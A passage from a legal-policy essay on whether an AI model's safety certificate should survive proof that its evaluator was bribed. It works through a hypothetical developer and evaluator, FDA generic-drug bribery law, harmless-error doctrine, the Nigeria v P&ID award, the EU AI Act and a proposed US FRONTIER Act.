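The American provision on bribery came out of a scandal at the FDA in the late 1980s. Makers of generic drugs, which are copies of existing medicines, can seek approval with a shorter ("abbreviated") application. Some complained that the FDA was treating them unfairly, but the agency would not investigate without proof. According to Lachman Consultants' *With John Dingell's Departure from Congress Maybe It Is Time to Reflect* (2014), one company hired a private investigator, who took a suspect's rubbish on collection nights, searched it and put it back before the collectors came. The evidence pointed to an FDA employee.

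By July 1989 the scandal had implicated seven of the 30 chemists and consumer information officers in the generic drugs division, according to the Pink Sheet's *Generic Drug Probe Includes Two More FDAers Being Investigated by US Attorney*. They had taken illegal payments from drug companies or accepted offers of them. Charles Chang, a review chemist, pleaded guilty to receiving more than $78,000. The Pink Sheet reported that a judge sentenced him to a year of work release, a $10,000 fine and 1,000 hours of community service.

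The inquiry soon spread from bribes to false data. The Los Angeles Times' *Only 2 of 12 Generic Drug Makers Found Free of Problems* listed some of what the FDA had found. Par Pharmaceutical and its subsidiary Quad had pleaded guilty to offering bribes for faster approval. Vitarine had admitted falsifying test data, and Bolar was accused of trying to pass off a brand-name drug as its own in tests. According to the Justice Department, Bolar sold over $65 million of its copy of the blood pressure drug Dyazide, and Vitarine sold over $10 million of its copy. Prosecutors eventually convicted at least seven drug companies, a laboratory and 29 people.

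The FDA could already withdraw an approval if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. That power covered companies that had faked their tests, but a company that had bribed a chemist only to move its application up the queue might have told the truth about its drug. In July 1989 John Dingell, the congressman leading the investigation, was still pressing the FDA to decide that it had the authority to withdraw approvals from corrupt firms, according to the Pink Sheet's *Par's Generic Version of Maxzide Recalled July 24 Due to Sample Switch*. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Seeks Ban on Generic Drugs From 2 Firms* reported that Par and Vitarine had voluntarily recalled more than two dozen drugs by the time the agency announced that it would try to remove them permanently.

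Congress filled the gap in 1992 after finding substantial evidence of "significant corruption" in these approvals, according to a note in the U.S. Code (2013). Under the U.S. Code's *Civil penalties*, a company that bribes an official over a generic drug application can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An informant can receive up to $250,000, which makes sense because outsiders rarely see the offence. The next section, 335c, requires an approval to be withdrawn if bribery or fraud "obtained, expedited, or otherwise facilitated" it, so a company that paid only for speed loses its approval even if its drug is good.

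Under the same part of the U.S. Code, the health secretary must still offer the company a hearing on any disputed facts that matter and issue a formal order, which the company has 60 days to challenge in a federal appeals court. The duty to withdraw approval applies no matter when the bribery took place, so a company cannot keep its approval by hiding the payment long enough, as it could under the rule by which Kathleen Smith lost her case.

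A similar law for AI would settle most of Tarn's case. The hearing would be about whether the $150,000 was a bribe and whether it helped Tarn get the certificate. If the authority found that it was and did, it would have to withdraw the certificate, even if Tarn proved that T3 was safe. This is stricter than the German rule, which leaves more to the authority's discretion, and it would make it harder for an authority to keep a certificate in place to avoid embarrassing itself or a large developer.

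### Stopping sales while the authority decides

The obvious objection is that an unsafe system stays in use while the authority decides. ReGen could lawfully sell the scaffold for two years after the newspaper report. With T3, a few weeks might be too long. If the model can help someone make a biological weapon, withdrawing its certificate after a year of hearings will not undo any harm done in the meantime.

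The usual reply is that an authority can suspend a clearance first and decide later whether to withdraw it. Whether T3 should be on sale this week needs a much faster answer than whether Tarn should lose its certificate. The American drug statute, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), lets the health secretary suspend an approval immediately on finding an imminent hazard to public health. The company then gets prompt notice and the chance of a quick hearing. Only the secretary, or whoever is acting as secretary, can do this, presumably because the step is so drastic.

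That test would not work well for T3. In October nobody knows whether the model is an imminent hazard, because the evaluator took money for the evaluation that should have established this. If the authority had to prove the danger before it could suspend the clearance, the bribe that helped Tarn get the clearance would also help Tarn keep it. An AI law could instead allow a suspension on credible evidence of corruption, at least where the evaluation concerned catastrophic harm. The suspension would need a time limit. Oxbow's team took five weeks, so eight weeks should be enough for a second firm to repeat the most important tests and for the authority to hold a first hearing.

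Suspending a clearance can harm honest developers and their customers. American Methyl lost most of its business because of a proposal alone, and a rival could do the same to an honest developer if any accusation were enough to stop sales. The hospital group might need several weeks to go back to sorting patient messages by hand. Since T3 runs on Tarn's own computers, the authority could order something narrower, such as stopping new sales and blocking questions about biology and hacking while existing customers carry on with ordinary work. That would only help if the blocks worked, so somebody independent would have to test them.

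In 1989 the FDA chose a milder course and let approvals stand while it checked the drugs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Popular Generic Drugs Face FDA Testing*, it tested 30 generic drugs that made up about three quarters of new generic prescriptions, and promised to announce and recall any that turned out to be unsafe. This was reasonable for medicines that patients were taking every day and that a laboratory could check in a few weeks, but it would be harder to defend for an AI model that might help cause a disaster before the results came in.

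Suspension also does nothing if the authority will not act. In the generic drug scandal, the people taking bribes worked for the agency responsible for withdrawing the approvals, and that agency had turned complaints away until a company produced evidence from somebody's rubbish. A lawsuit by carmakers ended the Petrocoal waiver. If T3's certificate is to stand until someone withdraws it, people outside the authority need a similar right to go to court and force a decision.

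## The view that only a fault that could have changed the result counts

Suppose a court orders the authority to decide about T3, and by then a second firm has tested the model honestly and found nothing wrong. On this view, the certificate should stand. People want a clearance so they can know whether a system is safe. If T3 is safe, withdrawing its clearance protects nobody, and the hospital group loses a system it depends on. The group might replace T3 with a rival's model that passed an easier test.

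Another argument is that almost every evaluation has faults. Testers run out of time, mislabel files and use slightly crude scoring rules. If any fault could invalidate a clearance, a competitor with good lawyers could overturn almost any clearance. The obvious way to separate the faults that matter from the rest is to ask whether they could realistically have changed the result. Under this test, a broken grader that passed a dangerous model is a material fault even if everyone involved was honest.

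### Harmless error and the burden of proof

American courts apply the harmless error rule from trials to the decisions of government agencies, which normally stand despite a mistake that did no harm. The Administrative Procedure Act (5 U.S.C. 706) requires courts reviewing them to take account of "the rule of prejudicial error".

In *Shinseki v Sanders* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court considered who has to prove whether a mistake was harmful. Woodrow Sanders, a veteran of the Second World War, said that a bazooka had exploded near his face in 1944 and that this later blinded him in his right eye. The Department of Veterans Affairs refused him a disability benefit because he had not shown that his service caused the blindness. But the department had broken a rule by not explaining in its letter to Sanders which evidence it would collect and which he had to find himself. An appeals court presumed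 that such mistakes were harmful unless the department showed otherwise.

The Supreme Court rejected that presumption by six votes to three. Justice Breyer wrote that outside criminal cases, the person attacking a decision normally has to explain how the mistake hurt them. Sanders lost because he could not name any evidence that a proper letter would have led him to find. In a second case decided with his, the department had not told Patricia Simmons how to prove that her hearing had got worse. The Court could not tell whether this mattered, so it sent her case back.

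Breyer's reasons for putting the burden on the challenger apply poorly to T3. He thought that the department would struggle to prove that no helpful evidence existed anywhere, and that the person complaining is usually at least as well placed as the department to explain the harm. A patient or rival who challenges T3's clearance has never seen the test files, which Tarn and Oxbow hold. If the challenger had to prove that the bribe mattered, Tarn would benefit whenever the bribed evaluator had kept poor notes.

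The ruling leaves some room for a different answer. Breyer accepted that courts may learn from experience which kinds of mistake usually do harm, and take that into account in later cases. He also allowed courts to weigh a mistake's effect on the public reputation of the proceedings. Both grounds seem to apply strongly to a secret payment to the person running the tests. Justice Souter, dissenting, would have made the department prove that its mistake was harmless, partly to give it a strong incentive to follow the rules, an incentive that developers and evaluators also need.

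American law is unsettled on this point. In the Supreme Court's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*, the FDA had refused to let companies sell flavoured e-cigarettes, but it had not read their marketing plans, which it had earlier called critical. The agency said this was harmless. According to WLF's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C* (2025), by a legal foundation that supported the companies, the case left open whether it mattered that the FDA had read very similar plans from other makers and refused them too. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) reports that the Court unanimously told the appeals court to reconsider harmless error but gave it little guidance. A post in the Yale Journal on Regulation points to a tension with an older rule that courts return a flawed decision to the agency rather than guess what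 it would have decided. The older rule has an advantage for T3, because a second firm can rerun the tests and nobody needs to guess what Oxbow would have found.

### Nigeria's $11 billion award

Arbitrators resemble Oxbow more closely than a government agency does, because they are private people whom the parties hire to reach a finding. In *The Federal Republic of Nigeria v Process & Industrial Developments Ltd*, the English High Court judge Knowles (2023) had to decide how fraud affects an arbitration award. In 2010 Nigeria signed a contract to supply gas to P&ID, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands, which was to build plants to process it. Neither side did so. P&ID went to arbitration, and in 2017 the tribunal ordered Nigeria to pay $6.6 billion. With interest, the debt had passed $11 billion by the time of Knowles's judgment.

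P&ID had bribed Grace Taiga, a legal officer at Nigeria's petroleum ministry, around the time of the contract. Knowles held that this did not by itself undermine the award, because English law treats a contract obtained by bribery as voidable and the parties had agreed that arbitrators would settle disputes about it. Nigeria had to show fraud in the arbitration itself, and it did. P&ID's co-founder Michael Quinn had left the bribes out of his statement to the tribunal on how the contract came about. P&ID had kept paying Taiga during the arbitration to keep her quiet. It had also held on to more than 40 of Nigeria's confidential legal documents, which let it check whether Nigeria had found out.

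Under the Arbitration Act 1996, even fraud is not grounds for overturning an award unless it caused "substantial injustice". Knowles relied on an earlier ruling that substantial injustice exists where the outcome "might well have been different" without the fault, so the complaining party does not have to show that a different outcome was probable. There is normally no substantial injustice if the outcome would have been the same. English courts apply this requirement even when an arbitrator appears biased, whereas American courts treat a judge's bias as structural error and do not ask about its effect.

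Knowles rejected P&ID's argument that Quinn's statement had not produced the award. If the tribunal had known about the bribes, he wrote, the arbitration would have been "completely different, and in ways strongly favourable to Nigeria". The arbitrators would have had to consider whether the contract was voidable, and would have treated the rest of Quinn's evidence differently. P&ID also said that the confidential documents had given it no advantage. Knowles did not try to trace the effect of each document, because he thought a court should be realistic about how much anyone can prove when dishonesty runs through a whole arbitration. Nigeria had defended itself badly, but he thought this did not cancel out the effect of the fraud.

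His approach would suit T3. The lead evaluator spent five weeks making choices that nobody can fully reconstruct, and anyone who knew about the $150,000 would read the rest of Oxbow's report with suspicion. Under the "might well" test, the bribe would almost certainly count as material even if nobody could identify a score it had changed.

The Act required Knowles to send the award back to the tribunal unless that would be inappropriate. P&ID asked him to do this, according to Gherson's *USD 11 billion award set aside by UK Court*, but in December 2023 he set the award aside. He thought the fraud went "to the root of the award" and saw no real prospect of justice from a second hearing, according to a lawyers' note on the case, NICArb's *Federal Republic of Nigeria v Process & Industrial Developments Ltd* (2024). A party can therefore be denied a second hearing even under a rule that depends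 on the effect of the fault.

Anyone who wants to copy the test should worry about two features of the case. Knowles noted that the result could easily have been different if a lawyer had drafted Quinn's statement a little more cautiously and P&ID had not kept the documents. P&ID would still have paid the same bribes for the contract. Nigeria also had to show that it could not have discovered the fraud earlier with reasonable diligence. The *Takhar* ruling removed that condition for court judgments, but Knowles held that it still applies to arbitration awards. Nigeria satisfied it because nothing had pointed specifically to bribery. An AI law should probably drop the condition, since customers cannot inspect an evaluator's bank account.

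### The FDA's 1991 policy on bribery and false data

The FDA adopted *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991) after investigators of the generic drug scandal found that four FDA employees had taken illegal gratuities and eleven companies had falsified data. Under the policy, the agency generally stops scientific review of a company's pending applications when bribery or fraud raises a significant question about the data in them. The company must resolve the doubts before review resumes. If it cannot, the FDA refuses approval without having to show that the drug is bad.

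To restore the FDA's confidence, a company would normally have to remove everyone involved in the wrongdoing from FDA matters and hire an outside consultant to look for more. The consultant would send its reports to the FDA and the company at the same time, and the FDA would then check them itself. One commenter on the draft policy had described a case in which a consultant missed false statements.

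Several commenters wanted the FDA to examine only applications with a direct link to the wrongdoing. The agency agreed to keep an assessment narrow where one person was wholly responsible and could have affected only a few applications. But it refused to limit every assessment this way, because every company that had given FDA employees illegal gratuities later turned out to have submitted fraudulent applications too.

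Two commenters argued that if an important new drug had only one maker, the FDA should not withdraw it unless the wrongdoing had compromised its safety or effectiveness. The FDA did not adopt this as a rule, but it let its managers consider how much patients needed a product. They could also keep reviewing urgent treatments, such as AIDS drugs, while checking the data.

The policy is stricter about false data than about bribery. If fraud has made an application's data unreliable, the FDA normally withdraws the approval even if the company offers good data to replace it. The company must file a new application, and its chief executive or another top official must certify that the application is accurate. The 1992 provision in the U.S. Code removed that difference for generic drugs by making bribery alone enough for withdrawal.

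If the authority applied the 1991 policy to Tarn, it would freeze its review of Tarn's next model, T4. T3 would stay on sale until the authority suspended or withdrew its certificate, although the authority could ask for new tests in the meantime. The FDA could ask a company to retest any product whose test data was in doubt, and gave as examples drugs that are difficult to manufacture or whose effective dose is close to a harmful one.

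### How much a bribe reveals about safety

The FDA's finding about companies that paid gratuities suggests that a bribe is itself evidence about the product. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much difference that evidence could make.

Suppose developers send 1,000 models for evaluation, and 800 of them are safe. An honest evaluation passes 95% of the 800 safe models, which is 760, and 10% of the 200 unsafe ones, which is 20. Of the 780 models that pass, 760 are safe, so a pass raises the chance that a model is safe from 80% to about 97%.

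Now suppose that in 30% of evaluations the evaluator passes the model whatever the tests show, and nobody knows which ones. Those 300 evaluations pass 240 safe models and 60 unsafe ones. The other 700 pass 532 safe models and 14 unsafe ones. A pass now raises the chance that a model is safe to only about 91%, so about one cleared model in 11 is unsafe, compared with one in 39 before.

If a developer is proven to have bribed its evaluator, its model can be less likely to be safe than one nobody has tested. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 developers have safe models and 200 have unsafe ones. Half of the developers with unsafe models bribe the evaluator because they expect to fail, and 5% of those with safe models do so, perhaps to get a quicker answer. Then 100 developers with unsafe models and 40 with safe ones pay bribes. If a bribed evaluator passes every model, the pass adds no information. The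 chance that a bribing developer's model is safe is therefore 40 in 140, or about 29%, compared with 80% for an untested model.

Suppose a second firm then tests the model honestly and passes it. Of the 40 safe models, 38 would pass, and so would 10 of the 100 unsafe ones, so the chance that the model is safe rises to 38 in 48, or about 79%. An ordinary model would have a 97% chance of being safe after an honest pass. After a proven bribe, the same pass only raises the chance to roughly that of an ordinary model before testing.

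Even if an honest evaluation in March would certainly have passed T3, so that the bribe didn't change the result, buyers would still have reason to trust T3 less than another model with the same test results. The bribe suggests that somebody at Tarn expected the model to fail. This is a serious problem for the view that only material faults count, because under that view this evidence has no bearing on whether the clearance is valid.

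The size of the problem depends on how much more often developers with unsafe models pay bribes:

| Share of developers with unsafe models who bribe | Share of developers with safe models who bribe | Chance of safety after a proven bribe | Chance after one honest pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 29% | 79% |
| 10% | 5% | 67% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 80% | 97% |

Nobody has measured these shares for AI developers. The generic drug cases offer only weak support for the top row, because the FDA was looking at companies it already suspected, and a company can submit false data about a drug that works. It also matters who paid the bribe. An executive who had seen T3's internal test results would know far more about its dangers than an outside investor in a hurry, so the investor's bribe would reveal less about them.

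### Re-evaluation

If the question is whether the system is safe, the natural remedy is to test it again. The FDA did this during the generic drug scandal. According to the Pink Sheet, the agency reviewed some approvals again, inspected more than 30 generic drug companies and began proceedings to withdraw approvals covering more than 30 drugs.

A second evaluation of T3 could test whether an honest evaluator would have passed it in March, or whether it is safe enough now. The answers may differ because testing methods improve quickly. Suppose a firm in November uses better tools to get T3 to break into a network, which no evaluator could have done in March. The bribe would then have made no difference to the March result, but leaving T3 on sale would be reckless. Whether T3 would have passed in March matters for deciding if Tarn's past sales were lawful, but the authority should use the best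 tests available to decide if sales can continue.

Whoever challenges the clearance should have to prove the bribe, since otherwise a rival could force Tarn into a second evaluation just by alleging one. After that, the burden of proof should move to Tarn, because it knows more about T3 than anyone else and can keep a copy of the version that Oxbow tested. If Tarn has deleted that version or cannot show that the copy is genuine, it should bear the consequences, since otherwise deleting the evidence would help it.

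The invented numbers also give a rough idea of how much Tarn should have to prove. If society normally accepts a 97% chance of safety, one honest pass is not enough after a bribe like the one in the table's top row. A second honest pass would bring T3 back to about 97% if the two evaluations were independent. If the second firm repeated the first firm's tests, it would probably miss the same dangers, and its pass would raise the chance of safety by much less. An authority could therefore require two evaluations by separate firms with different methods, or a single one that is much harder to pass.

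Tarn should pay for this at the start, even if an outside investor turns out to have paid the bribe. Tarn wants the clearance, and the public should not fund an evaluation that Tarn already owed. Tarn could later recover the cost from Oxbow or from whoever paid the bribe. The authority should collect the money before the work begins so a dispute over the bill cannot delay the tests.

But re-evaluation does little to deter future bribes. In another invented example, a developer with an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing an honest evaluation. Bribing the evaluator guarantees clearance, and one bribe in five is discovered. If the only consequence is an honest second evaluation, the developer has an 80% chance of never being caught and a 2% chance of being caught but passing the second time. Bribery therefore raises its chance of ending up with a clearance from 10% to 82%. Even a developer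 with a safe model would gain, since its chance would rise from 95% to 99%.

Customers can keep a model that has passed again even if the developer has to give up its profits. But taking back the profits is not enough to deter bribery. If Tarn made $10 million from the bribe and had a four in five chance of escaping detection, it would have to expect to lose more than $50 million when caught for the bribe not to be worth the risk. A court may be unwilling to impose a fine that large, or a small developer may be unable to pay it. That is a practical reason to take away the clearance as well, as Congress did for generic drugs, even when a second evaluation shows that the product was safe all along.

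## What AI laws and bills say about clearances from a disqualified evaluator

The main AI laws and bills have no rule like the one Congress passed for generic drugs approved through bribery. They set out in some detail how an evaluator can lose its licence, but mostly do not specify what happens to the clearances it has already given.

### Which systems need a European certificate

Of the texts discussed here, only the EU AI Act creates a certificate that a developer may need before it can sell a system. Most developers will never need one. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, notified bodies will assess two groups of high-risk systems: biometric systems, such as face recognition, and AI in products covered by existing EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Makers of these products can still follow recognised technical standards instead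 of using a notified body if the law on that product allows it. Developers of biometric systems had a similar choice under the original Act. For other sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, developers assess their own systems.

No developer needs one of these certificates yet. The high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for biometric systems and other listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market when the rules start needs no certificate until its design changes significantly. The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025.

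As a general-purpose language model, T3 would not need a certificate, because the Act's rules for such models do not involve notified bodies. Suppose instead that it is 2029 and Tarn sells a medical device that uses T3 to sort patients' messages by urgency. The device needs a certificate, Oxbow is the notified body, and the bribe is the same as before. The European Commission will supervise many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but national authorities will still supervise them in some sectors that have their own supervisors. The example assumes that medical devices are one of those sectors.

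### How Oxbow would lose its designation

Article 31 of the EU AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the developer whose system it assesses, that developer's competitors, and other businesses with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not take a direct part in designing, marketing or using high-risk AI, or do anything else that might conflict with their integrity as assessors. The article names consultancy as its one example of a conflicting activity, so calling the $150,000 a consulting fee would not help Oxbow.

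The article does not specifically ban pay that depends on the result, though such pay would surely conflict with an assessor's integrity. It also has no specific rule on investors. The "other businesses" are manufacturers, importers, distributors, authorised representatives and companies that use the system. If an outside investor bribed the evaluator, the authority would have to rely on the general duty of integrity, which seems broad enough to cover this.

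Each EU country has a notifying authority, which designates and supervises notified bodies. Under Article 36 of the EU AI Act, an authority that has good reason to think a body no longer meets the requirements must investigate without delay and let the body respond. If the authority confirms the problem, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The body then has 10 days to tell the developers it works for, and the authority has three months to report to the Commission and the other EU countries on how the decision affects the body's certificates.

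A national authority might be reluctant to act against a body it chose. Under Article 37, the Commission can also investigate and ask the country to take action. If the country does not, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation.

### Certificates that a notified body "unduly issued"

Under the EU AI Act, a notified body's certificates do not automatically end when it loses its designation. The authority that withdrew the designation must require the body to suspend or withdraw any certificates it "unduly issued", by a reasonable deadline that the authority sets. Other certificates can stay valid for nine months after the body lost its designation if an authority in the developer's country confirms that the system poses no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Another notified body must also take immediate responsibility for the system and finish its own assessment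 within 12 months of the first body losing its designation.

The authority in the developer's country can extend the nine months by three months at a time, up to "12 months in total". It is unclear whether the 12 months include the first nine. If they do, only one extension is possible, which would fit the deadline for the new assessment. Otherwise, a certificate could last 21 months after its issuer lost its designation.

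The conditions are easier if the authority only suspends or restricts the designation. The certificates remain valid if the authority confirms within a month that they involve no risk and sets a timetable for fixing the body's problems. They can also remain valid if the body issues no new certificates during the suspension or restriction and can still monitor the systems it has certified. If it cannot monitor them, the developer has three months to confirm that another body has temporarily taken over.

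This is largely the view that a clearance stands until someone withdraws it. Article 36 does not specify whether withdrawing a certificate applies back to the date it was issued, so it gives no clear basis for treating Tarn's sales between April and October as unlawful.

The article also does not define "unduly issued". The term plainly covers a certificate that Oxbow issued for a dangerous device without testing it properly. It is less clear whether it covers a certificate for a safe device if the only problem was the bribe.

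Tarn would point to the EU AI Act's stated purpose for withdrawing these certificates, which is to ensure "the continuing conformity of high-risk AI systems on the market". A device that meets every requirement conforms even if someone took a bribe, so withdrawing its certificate would not serve that purpose. On this reading, a certificate is undue only if the fault could have changed the result.

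The authority could answer that a developer is entitled to a certificate only after an independent body has examined its system, and that no independent body examined this one. It could add that when a body loses its designation, even certificates that were not "unduly issued" must pass a risk check to stay valid. If the term meant only that a system was dangerous, it would hardly be needed, since a dangerous system would fail that check anyway. Tarn might reply that the term would still have some use, because a system can break a requirement, such as one on record-keeping, without endangering anybody.

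The authority seems to have the better argument, because Article 44 deals separately with systems that no longer meet the requirements. Under that article, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the system's certificate unless the developer fixes the problem by a deadline. The body must give reasons, and the developer can appeal. Article 36 is about failings in the evaluator, and would add little if it covered only failings in the system. Article 36 also allows a compromise, since the authority can have Tarn's certificate suspended while another body tests the device.

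Even on the authority's reading, a certificate obtained by bribery could remain in force if the device is safe. The duty to deal with unduly issued certificates arises only once the authority has restricted, suspended or withdrawn the body's designation. Suppose Oxbow dismisses the evaluator at once and tightens its controls, and the authority concludes that Oxbow now meets the requirements. The authority would then have no reason to restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, so the duty would never arise. Article 44 would not help either, because the device meets the requirements. The authority could avoid this problem by restricting Oxbow's designation for a few months, which would trigger the duty.

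It is also odd that the disqualified body has to suspend or withdraw its own certificates. Oxbow's managers might not want to admit how many evaluations had gone wrong, or the company might be insolvent by then. Article 36 lets the authority set a deadline but gives it no express power to withdraw a certificate itself. The authority must make sure somebody keeps Oxbow's files, which a second evaluator would need. If a device may be dangerous, the authority in the developer's country must take any measures needed to avoid the risk.

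Oxbow could close down before the investigation ended. When a notified body stops work voluntarily, the EU AI Act lets its certificates stay valid for nine months if another body agrees to take responsibility for them. This rule has no exception for unduly issued certificates and does not require anyone to confirm that there is no risk. The authority must then withdraw Oxbow's designation, which should revive the duty to deal with undue certificates, but by then Oxbow may have no staff left to do it.

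### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed U.S. proposal is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It was still in committee in September. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a vote in December.

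Only a handful of companies would need an IVO, a licensed private verifier, under the bill: developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Tarn, with perhaps $40 million from six months of T3 sales, is far too small, so the rest of the example assumes a much larger Tarn.

The IVO would assess whether the company's safety framework, management and monitoring keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, rather than certify a single model. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines that risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. A bad report would not by itself stop sales. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the recommended fixes, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether it thinks that is enough.

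The bill's bans on shared financial interests and on pay tied to results apply to a different evaluation, the yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own framework. A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would have 180 days to write the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs. The bill itself requires the lead assessor to sign each report and certify that it is accurate and that the IVO has no conflicts, but at Oxbow the person signing might be the one who took the bribe.

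### What happens to reports when an IVO loses its licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on finding that its assessment plan was misleading, that it had seriously departed from the plan, or that its methods were obsolete. The IVO would also lose its licence if a change compromised its independence from the AI industry or if it breached its duties under the bill. The final ground is that models it verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. The list does not name bribery, but Oxbow's false statement that it had no conflicts would probably count as a breach of duty.

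The U.S. House of Representatives bill has no rule on what happens to an IVO's earlier reports when the IVO loses its licence. Tarn would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. If the Under Secretary revoked Oxbow's licence in October, the bill would not require Tarn to take down the April report or add a warning to it. The Under Secretary could perhaps add such a requirement by regulation, since the bill includes a general power to make rules for the licensing scheme. State legislatures might not be able to add one, because the bill would stop them from imposing new obligations on AI developers about outside audits of catastrophic risk.

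Under the bill's correction procedure, an IVO must send the Under Secretary and the developer a supplemental report within seven days of determining, "in light of new information", that an earlier favourable finding "is no longer valid". The discovery of a bribe would be new information. But "no longer valid" suggests a finding that was sound when the IVO made it and later went out of date, as when a model turns out to have new abilities, whereas a bought finding was never sound. A court would probably not let Oxbow avoid the rule on that ground, because an IVO that knew its report was worthless and kept quiet would defeat the rule's purpose.

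A more serious weakness is that the seven days start only when the IVO decides that its finding is no longer valid. If the bribed evaluator runs the Tarn account, the IVO may never make that decision. The procedure works best for honest mistakes and for cases where Oxbow's managers discover the bribe and want to save the company's reputation.

But the Under Secretary does not have to wait for Oxbow. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Under Secretary can order a new assessment at any time, for reasons that include the need to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". Such a re-evaluation suits the view that only material faults count. The bill does not require a different IVO to carry it out, though an Under Secretary who suspected bribery would presumably insist on one. Using a different IVO matters because developers would choose their own, which has obvious risks. Both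 the developer and the IVO must keep each report and its supporting material for at least five years, so the second IVO should have records to check. If it found a serious weakness, it would recommend fixes, but the April report would remain in place beside the new one.

### Stopping the model and suing the evaluator

If the April report is worthless, the government may want to stop T3 until somebody has tested it honestly. The U.S. House bill lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model only if the Secretary finds that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A corrupt evaluation is not a ground for such an order, so the bill has the same weakness as the American rule on suspending drug approvals.

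The Secretary can act faster by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary determination of imminent risk. Proof of the bribe might support that determination, since it is some evidence that T3 is unsafe. The Secretary could also limit the order to particular users or uses.

A provisional order lasts no more than 45 days. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary has 30 days to decide, and the order lapses seven days after the decision. If Tarn asked for a hearing on the day the order arrived, the order could expire after 37 days. Oxbow's original evaluation took 35 days, so a second firm would have to start almost at once to finish in time. The Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed, but it requires a full written finding of imminent risk.

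Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps in their safety measures before a catastrophe is imminent. One way would be to let the government suspend a model's release when there is credible evidence of a corrupt evaluation, though Fathom did not propose this.

If T3 contributed to a catastrophe, the victims would find it hard to sue Oxbow. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, an IVO is immune from claims over catastrophic harm from a model it assessed, as long as it had a licence at the time of the assessment, even if the licence is later revoked. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused through wilful misconduct. The victim must prove both the misconduct and its effect by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in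 most civil cases. The victim cannot demand Oxbow's documents until Oxbow has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

Taking a bribe to pass a dangerous model looks like wilful misconduct, at least if the law treats the evaluator's act as Oxbow's own. But a family whose relative died would also have to prove that the bribe led to the death, which is far harder than showing that it could realistically have changed the result. A bank that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack would have no claim against Oxbow, even if it could prove the bribe, because the exception does not cover financial loss. The immunity belongs to the organisation, so the bank might still sue the evaluator personally, although few evaluators could pay damages that large.

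The immunity presumably exists because no firm would assess models for an ordinary fee if one honest mistake could expose it to unlimited damages. That reason does not apply to bribery, so Congress could keep the protection for honest IVOs and still let victims recover all their losses from one that sold a favourable report. The bill also prohibits IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations in their reports but sets no fine for doing so, while developers face up to $1 million a day for breaking many of its rules.

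### Connecticut's pilot and a failed bill in California

Connecticut's scheme is smaller and voluntary. A consumer protection official could approve up to five IVOs for a pilot programme from July 2027 to June 2030, according to *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's April analysis of a bill that the state Senate had amended. Each IVO would sign an agreement with the state that included procedures for suspending or revoking a developer's verification.

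In private suits over injury or property damage, a developer could use its verification as evidence only for the risks that the state had approved the IVO to assess. It could not use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. A developer would lose this benefit if it misled the IVO, acted wilfully or recklessly, or failed to make a correction that the IVO required.

Suppose the hospital group's patients sue Tarn in Connecticut over harm from T3. They could argue that Tarn acted wilfully by bribing the evaluator and misled Oxbow by hiding the payment. If the court agreed, it would exclude the verification even if no one had revoked it, and apparently regardless of whether T3 would have passed anyway. But if an outside investor had paid the bribe without Tarn's knowledge, none of the exclusions would clearly apply. Tarn could then show the jury its verification, the patients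 could tell the jury about the bribe, and the jury would decide how much weight to give the verification.

The official could suspend or revoke an IVO's approval if its process was misleading, it was not independent, or a verified model caused the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and this exposed a serious flaw in its methods. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research mentions no rule on the verifications that such an IVO had already issued. Those verifications would seem to last until someone revoked them under the procedures in the IVO's agreement, and after a scandal the IVO might no longer be able to do that.

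California considered a similar idea in SB 813, a 2025 bill that would have let private bodies certify AI models and given their developers some protection in injury suits. The bill failed, so no California court will have to decide what legal effect a corrupt certification under it would have.

### The White House accord

Companies are due to hire auditors by 31 December under the White House accord, which is voluntary and creates no certificate. If an auditor turned out to have taken a bribe, a court would therefore have nothing to declare void. The accord would not legally require the company to disown the audit and pay for another, and the company could leave the report on its website.

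None of these texts makes a clearance void from the start because of corruption. The table shows which position each comes closest to.

| Text | Closest position | How it treats a clearance from a corrupt evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The clearance stands until someone withdraws it | The notified body must suspend or withdraw certificates it "unduly issued". If that term covers only systems that fail the requirements, the Act moves closer to the view that only material faults count |
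| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The clearance stands until someone withdraws it, but nobody has an express power to withdraw a report | The IVO loses its licence. Its reports remain, though the IVO must correct them and the government can order a new assessment |
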